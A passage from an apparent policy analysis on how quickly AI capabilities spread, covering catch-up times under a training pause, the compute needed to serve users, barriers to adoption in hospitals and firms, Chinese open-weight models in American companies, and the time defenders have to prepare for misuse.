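| 7% | 9.1 months | 5.9 months | 3.6 months |
| 18% | 7.6 months | 4.6 months | 2.6 months |
| 100%, with no diffusion | 4.4 months | 2.4 months | 1.2 months |

A follower that is six months behind the leader but has as much compute needs only 4.4 months to make the progress that took the leader six, even without copying anything, because it has more chips than the leader had at that stage.

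The follower in the main scenario seems to have too little compute to represent China's leading developers. Anthropic spends ten times as much as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, which suggests a share nearer 10 per cent. In the model, a follower with that share would need about eight or nine months at the start of a pause and about three months two years into it.

The shrinking catch-up time makes an agreement harder to maintain. A country has less time to discover cheating and respond, so both sides need to pay for more monitoring. With the costs and benefits Gan assigns, they would stop finding the agreement worthwhile after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to almost 32 months, and doubling it means they never agree. These results depend on invented values, but more generally, a pause that limits training but not the growth of computing power lets each side break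 out faster every year. The AI Futures Project has also warned that compute left unused under an agreement could lead to very fast progress once the agreement ended.

In Gan's model, a leader can safely stop for longer if the follower's research capacity grows more slowly or if knowledge diffuses more slowly. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, as chip restrictions might, adds 1.3 months to the 12-month catch-up time, while halving the rate of diffusion adds 2.9 months. Gan's inputs already make the follower depend mostly on diffusion, so this difference doesn't show that protecting secrets works better than restricting chips.

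### Anthropic's six-week delay

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that developers should slow down so that work on preventing risks can keep up. Anthropic has decided to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, but the AI Futures Project estimates that this postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

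The estimate comes from the group's model of AI progress, and Lifland thinks it is slightly too low. The delay affects pretraining but not Anthropic's other research. Its researchers can keep running experiments and improving their methods, so the next training run should start later but benefit from that work.

A complete halt would cause a longer delay. By the formula above, stopping all capability research for six weeks at the start of Gan's scenario would delay the final AI by about 15 days, because growing compute would make up the rest of the lost time. The comparison is rough because the two models measure progress towards different milestones, but it suggests that continuing research accounts for much of the difference between a delay of 15 days and one of two or three.

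Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, and Lifland expects this to have a larger effect. If Anthropic kept to this wait throughout the period of rapid progress, the full automation of AI research would be delayed by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei has proposed a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The delays are short because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

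A waiting period temporarily removes the help each new model gives to research. That help is one of the feedbacks that Stein-Perlman expects to limit catch-up. The lab can still use its chips for research with the older model, so a waiting period should create less overhang than a ban on training.

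## Does a capability that has spread get used sooner?

When more developers offer a capability and its price falls, people who can use it without preparation usually start sooner, as long as there are enough chips to serve them. Hospitals, factories and government offices gain much less time, because they also have to change how they work. Those changes can take years, while extra chips help a developer that is behind catch up only months sooner.

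### The chips needed to serve users

Training a model is a single large job, but running it takes chips every time someone asks a question. For each token it reads or writes, the model does about two operations per active parameter, one multiplication and one addition. The output of a group of chips is therefore

tokens per second = chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation ÷ operations per token

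Utilisation is the share of its top speed that a chip actually reaches. Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of an H100, and they reach 10 per cent of that speed. A model with 100 billion active parameters needs 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token, so the chips produce

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.1 ÷ (2 × 10¹¹) = 5 million tokens per second

At 50 tokens a second each, 100,000 copies of the model can run at once. If each user kept a copy busy for five minutes a day and demand stayed level around the clock, the developer could serve about 29 million people. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. Giving them all five minutes a day would take about 240,000 of these chips. By contrast, 10,000 chips running at 40 per cent of their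 top speed could repeat DeepSeek-R1's training in about 12 days, based on Epoch AI's estimate of its training compute. A developer can therefore have enough chips to train a strong model but far too few to serve it worldwide.

Utilisation is low because the chips spend much of their time waiting for memory. They fetch the model's parameters to write each token, but one fetch can serve many users at once. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculates the effect for Kimi K2.6 on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. In theory, memory limits the rack's output until about 870 people are using it, and arithmetic limits it after that. With only ten users, the rack would produce less than 2 per cent as many tokens as with 870. The real drop is smaller, because a mixture-of-experts model doesn't have to fetch all its parameters for so few people. One busy data centre can therefore serve more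 people than the same chips divided among many small owners, so spreading chips more widely doesn't always spread the use of AI.

The chips also have to read each request, including any accompanying documents and earlier messages. Reading is more efficient than writing because the model can process all the text at once. If the chips reach 50 per cent of their top speed while reading, a token takes a fifth as much chip time to read as to write. The table shows what the 10,000 chips can do on that assumption.

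| Type of use | Tokens read per token written | Tokens written per second | Copies writing 50 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing only | 0 | 5 million | 100,000 |
| Ordinary request | 8 | 1.9 million | 38,000 |
| Coding agent | 25 | 830,000 | 17,000 |
| Long coding session | 128 | 190,000 | 3,800 |

Under the same assumptions, each chip in Epoch AI's rack would write about 6,000 tokens a second on ordinary requests. Epoch AI fitted its own model to real tests and got about 5,600. The table is probably too optimistic for the longest sessions, because the work of relating each word to all the others grows quickly as the text gets longer. Developers can avoid some of that work by storing text the model has already read.

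With twice as many chips, a developer could run twice as many copies of a model, or the same number of copies of a model with twice as many active parameters. It could also serve the same users and let the model write twice as much reasoning before each answer. Extra chips do less to speed up a single copy, because its speed depends mostly on how fast the chips can fetch data and pass results to one another.

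### Do chips limit use now?

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia's newest chips, which made up about 40 per cent of the world's AI computing power, could write between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second with Kimi K2.6. The low figure is for long coding sessions and the high one for ordinary requests. Demand was somewhere between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second. It seemed to be growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to serve it grew 3.4-fold. On 1 June, Epoch AI concluded that a "compute crunch" was near, if it had not already begun. For coding agents, for example, the chips could write 6 billion tokens a second. If demand was at the top of its range, it would overtake that capacity in

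ln(6 ÷ 4) ÷ ln(10 ÷ 3.4) = 0.38 years

or about four and a half months.

The tenfold figure is a poor measure of unmet demand, though, because it comes from tokens that companies had already processed. If use grew tenfold while hardware capacity grew 3.4-fold, then smaller models, better software or busier chips must have supplied the remaining factor of about three. Prices and rationing are better evidence of a shortage. Chip rental prices rose in early 2026, and Anthropic reduced its customers' quotas at busy times of day.

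Capacity has since grown faster than Epoch AI expected. Its researcher Jason Li found in November that the capacity to serve agents had grown 4.6-fold in one year, compared with 2.6-fold for arithmetic alone (*AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*). His measure, from Li (2026), *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, also counts memory and communication between chips. This growth is still less than half of tenfold, and Epoch AI said the same month that demand for chips still exceeded supply.

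The shortage matters most for heavy users. Google could use a trillion-parameter model to answer every request it receives and still need less than 1 per cent of the 20 billion tokens a second. But Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a single month, which Epoch AI converts to about a million written tokens per employee per day. With the model and chips in the example above, Meta would need about 12,000 chips for its own staff.

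The shortage may also be temporary. Evans, in *Ways to think about token pricing*, attributes the shortage in the first half of 2026 to essentially one use, software development, and expects a trillion dollars or more of new data centres. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, use expected memory supplies to estimate how many agents the chips produced from 2025 to 2027 could run. By their estimate, agents based on the most capable models, running nonstop, could work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees, compared with about 100 million knowledge workers in the United States.

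Li and Bye think demand may not keep up. If companies sold only a fifth of that capacity at current prices, they would earn $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. Leading developers will earn about $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027 if their revenue keeps growing fivefold annually. Lower prices could close some of the gap by attracting more customers, but otherwise some chips would sit idle because customers weren't ready to use them.

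### Barriers to adoption

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will take decades to transform the economy, because people and institutions change slowly. In their account, better AI methods first have to become useful products, and then organisations have to adopt them and reorganise their work around them. Progress at one stage doesn't guarantee progress at the next.

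In "AI as Normal Technology," Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a tool made by the health software company Epic to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so some of the cases it flagged were ones doctors had already noticed. Hospital staff who have read about this will want to run their own trials before they trust another tool, even if many companies offer one.

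Suppose a hospital waits six months for an affordable version of a new capability, then spends three years on approval, trials, connecting it to patient records and training staff. If chip diffusion halves the first wait, the hospital starts using the capability three months earlier, which shortens the whole process by 7 per cent. The indirect effect could be larger, because cheap models let more companies build products for hospitals, and some of those products may be easier to install.

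Current models also fall short of what many employers need. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. A company using models that fall short has to pay someone to check the results, which reduces the benefit of cheap tokens.

Differences between industries are consistent with these barriers. In early 2024, researchers at the US Census Bureau found that 18.1 per cent of firms in the information sector used AI, compared with 1.4 per cent in construction and in agriculture. All these firms could buy the same chatbots at the time, so access to chips can't explain much of the gap. Use has risen since then.

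A small change to a product sometimes increases use more than wider access does. According to Sam Altman, less than 1 per cent of ChatGPT's free users used reasoning models on a given day until GPT-5 came out in August 2025, almost a year after OpenAI's first such model. The figure rose to 7 per cent within days because ChatGPT began turning on reasoning automatically for some questions. OpenAI had also limited free users' access to reasoning, so chips were part of the explanation.

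Overall, people have taken up AI quickly. Bengio and colleagues report that it has spread faster than the personal computer did, and Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that near-daily use had more than doubled. But comparisons with the personal computer can mislead, because a computer cost thousands of dollars and a chatbot can be free. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 survey in which 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it was involved in only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

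The 69-year gap between two forecasts in a widely cited survey of AI researchers reflects how people respond to the words "task" and "occupation" more than how long adoption takes. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median respondent in 2023 expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2047, but did not expect full automation of labour until 2116. It explains the gap by saying that the second milestone requires economic deployment as well as capability. However, both survey questions asked what machines could do, and told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption".

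### How long did earlier technologies take?

The economic historian Paul David studied a much slower case in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). The first commercial power stations opened in the early 1880s, but around 1900, electric motors still drove less than 5 per cent of the machinery in American factories. They took roughly another 20 years to reach half.

Steam-powered factories had one large engine that drove all the machines through overhead shafts and belts. At first, many owners just replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts, which saved relatively little. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then arrange the machines in the order of the work and move production into cheaper single-storey buildings. But few wanted to rebuild a factory that still worked, so the change came only as old buildings and equipment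 wore out. David estimated that electrification accounted for about half of the acceleration in manufacturing productivity in the 1920s.

More power stations would not have been enough to get the factories rebuilt, although cheaper electricity gave owners a better reason to rebuild. A company that adds a chatbot without changing its office routine is like the owner who replaced only the engine. But most AI users don't need new buildings, and an AI agent can write some of the software that connects it to a company's existing systems, so four decades seems too long for most office work. It is more plausible for hospitals or power grids, where equipment lasts for decades and regulators have to approve changes.

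Technologies have also taken a long time to spread between countries. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn examined 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that, on average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. Newer technologies spread faster than older ones. Comin and Martí Mestieri later found that the gap between rich and poor countries had narrowed in how soon a technology arrived but widened in how much they used it.

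AI may be following the same pattern. It arrived almost everywhere at once, but Bengio and colleagues report that more than half the population uses it in some countries, while adoption is probably below 10 per cent across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Chips are even more unevenly distributed. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, 72 per cent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. But someone in Kenya can use a model that runs in Virginia, so a lack of local chips does little to explain low adoption. Income, internet access and how well a model handles local languages probably matter more. Local chips would help most where a government or company can't send its data abroad.

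### Chinese models in American companies

American companies have been quick to adopt Chinese open-weight models. After investigating this for seven months, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported in November 2026 that companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the leading models, and that no American open-weight model matches them on both price and performance.

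Airbnb runs its own versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). One helps with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. The food delivery company DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models, each of which cost at least $5,000 to run. Both companies were investigated along with Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Smalley's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026) adds that the three companies used Chinese models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory.

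These companies faced few of the barriers that a hospital does. They had engineers who could install a model, customer service software to connect it to, and tasks where a mistake usually does little harm. They also didn't have to negotiate with a supplier. Airbnb and DoorDash both said they had no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer and had paid none.

Airbnb didn't need many chips either. If each exchange or summary is an ordinary request of 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out, the workload would need about 20 of the 10,000 chips in the earlier example, plus some spare capacity for busy hours. Qwen models are often much smaller than the one in that example, so the real number could be lower. In this case, Alibaba's training chips mattered more than the chips Airbnb used to run the model, because Airbnb could easily have rented more.

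The case is limited evidence because the committees chose three technology companies that they knew were using Chinese models, and nobody has a good count of how many others do. Companies can download the models for free, so spending figures are a poor measure of how many use them. The published examples also don't show how long each company waited after a model's release, so they can't be used to measure how long a capability takes to come into wide use.

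Removing a model can take longer than installing it. DoorDash estimated that it would need six months to replace one Chinese model in a larger system. For this reason, the committees warn of dependence and compare the models to Huawei equipment. Congress eventually set up a $5 billion programme to remove that equipment from American networks. The committees also report that some newer Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Such restrictions could make it harder for American companies to adopt the next generation.

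### Less time for defenders

Faster spread also gives society less time to prepare for misuse. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls this time an "adaptation buffer". It begins when experts can clearly foresee a dangerous capability, and ends when the capability is widely available. In its simplest form,

buffer = warning before the first demonstration + lag until wide availability

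If experts foresee a capability six months before it first appears, and open-weight models match it six months after, defenders have a year to prepare. If wider access to chips shortens the second period to four months, defenders have ten months, unless experts also foresee the capability earlier.

Toner wants the buffer to start earlier and end later. Leading companies can test for dangerous capabilities earlier, for example by measuring how much a model helps people without expert training. Developers can also keep the strongest models private for a while before anyone releases an equivalent openly. Defenders could use the time to help operators of critical infrastructure improve their security, build defensive tools with the best models available, stockpile protective equipment, and improve disease monitoring.

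Toner opposes indefinite efforts to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading. A 2025 strategy by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang had that aim, and proposed tracking advanced chips, securing model weights and adding safeguards to models. She argues that as a given capability gets cheaper, enforcement would have to cover more and more people, and eventually their home computers. She considers export controls more realistic for limiting who can build the largest clusters, since those may need hundreds of thousands of advanced chips.

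Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* makes a related argument about the effort nonproliferation takes. Nuclear nonproliferation has needed an international agency, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, even with the advantage that nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium. Chips, like uranium, are physical objects that inspectors can count, but a model's weights are a file that anyone can copy.

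Recent experience suggests the buffer can be short. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer reported in September 2026 that a new open-weight model from Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) was comparable to Claude Mythos Preview at some cyber tasks. Mythos Preview had been considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. With a five-month lag, a water company that needs a year to strengthen its systems would finish in time only if it started seven months before the capability first appeared.

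The barriers that slow ordinary adoption also slow defenders. A hospital has to test a security update before installing it, and a local government may have to wait for next year's budget. Attackers need neither approval nor staff training, and may need only a few copies of a model, so a shortage of chips for serving millions of users would hardly slow them. Wider access to chips could therefore bring misuse forward more than useful work in hospitals or government. It does help defenders check large amounts of software for weaknesses, which takes a lot of inference compute.

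*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) also recommends more work on adaptation, to complement limits on what AI systems can do. It calls a society's capacity to adapt "resilience". Defenders can build some of this capacity before they know which threat will come first, because backup systems and plans for restoring services help after many kinds of attack.

Toner is not confident that adaptation will be enough. Several threats could arrive within a few years, or some defences could be very hard to build. Someone might also discover a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. The lag would then be close to zero, because people would already have the models and the chips to run them, and any warning for defenders would have to come before the discovery.
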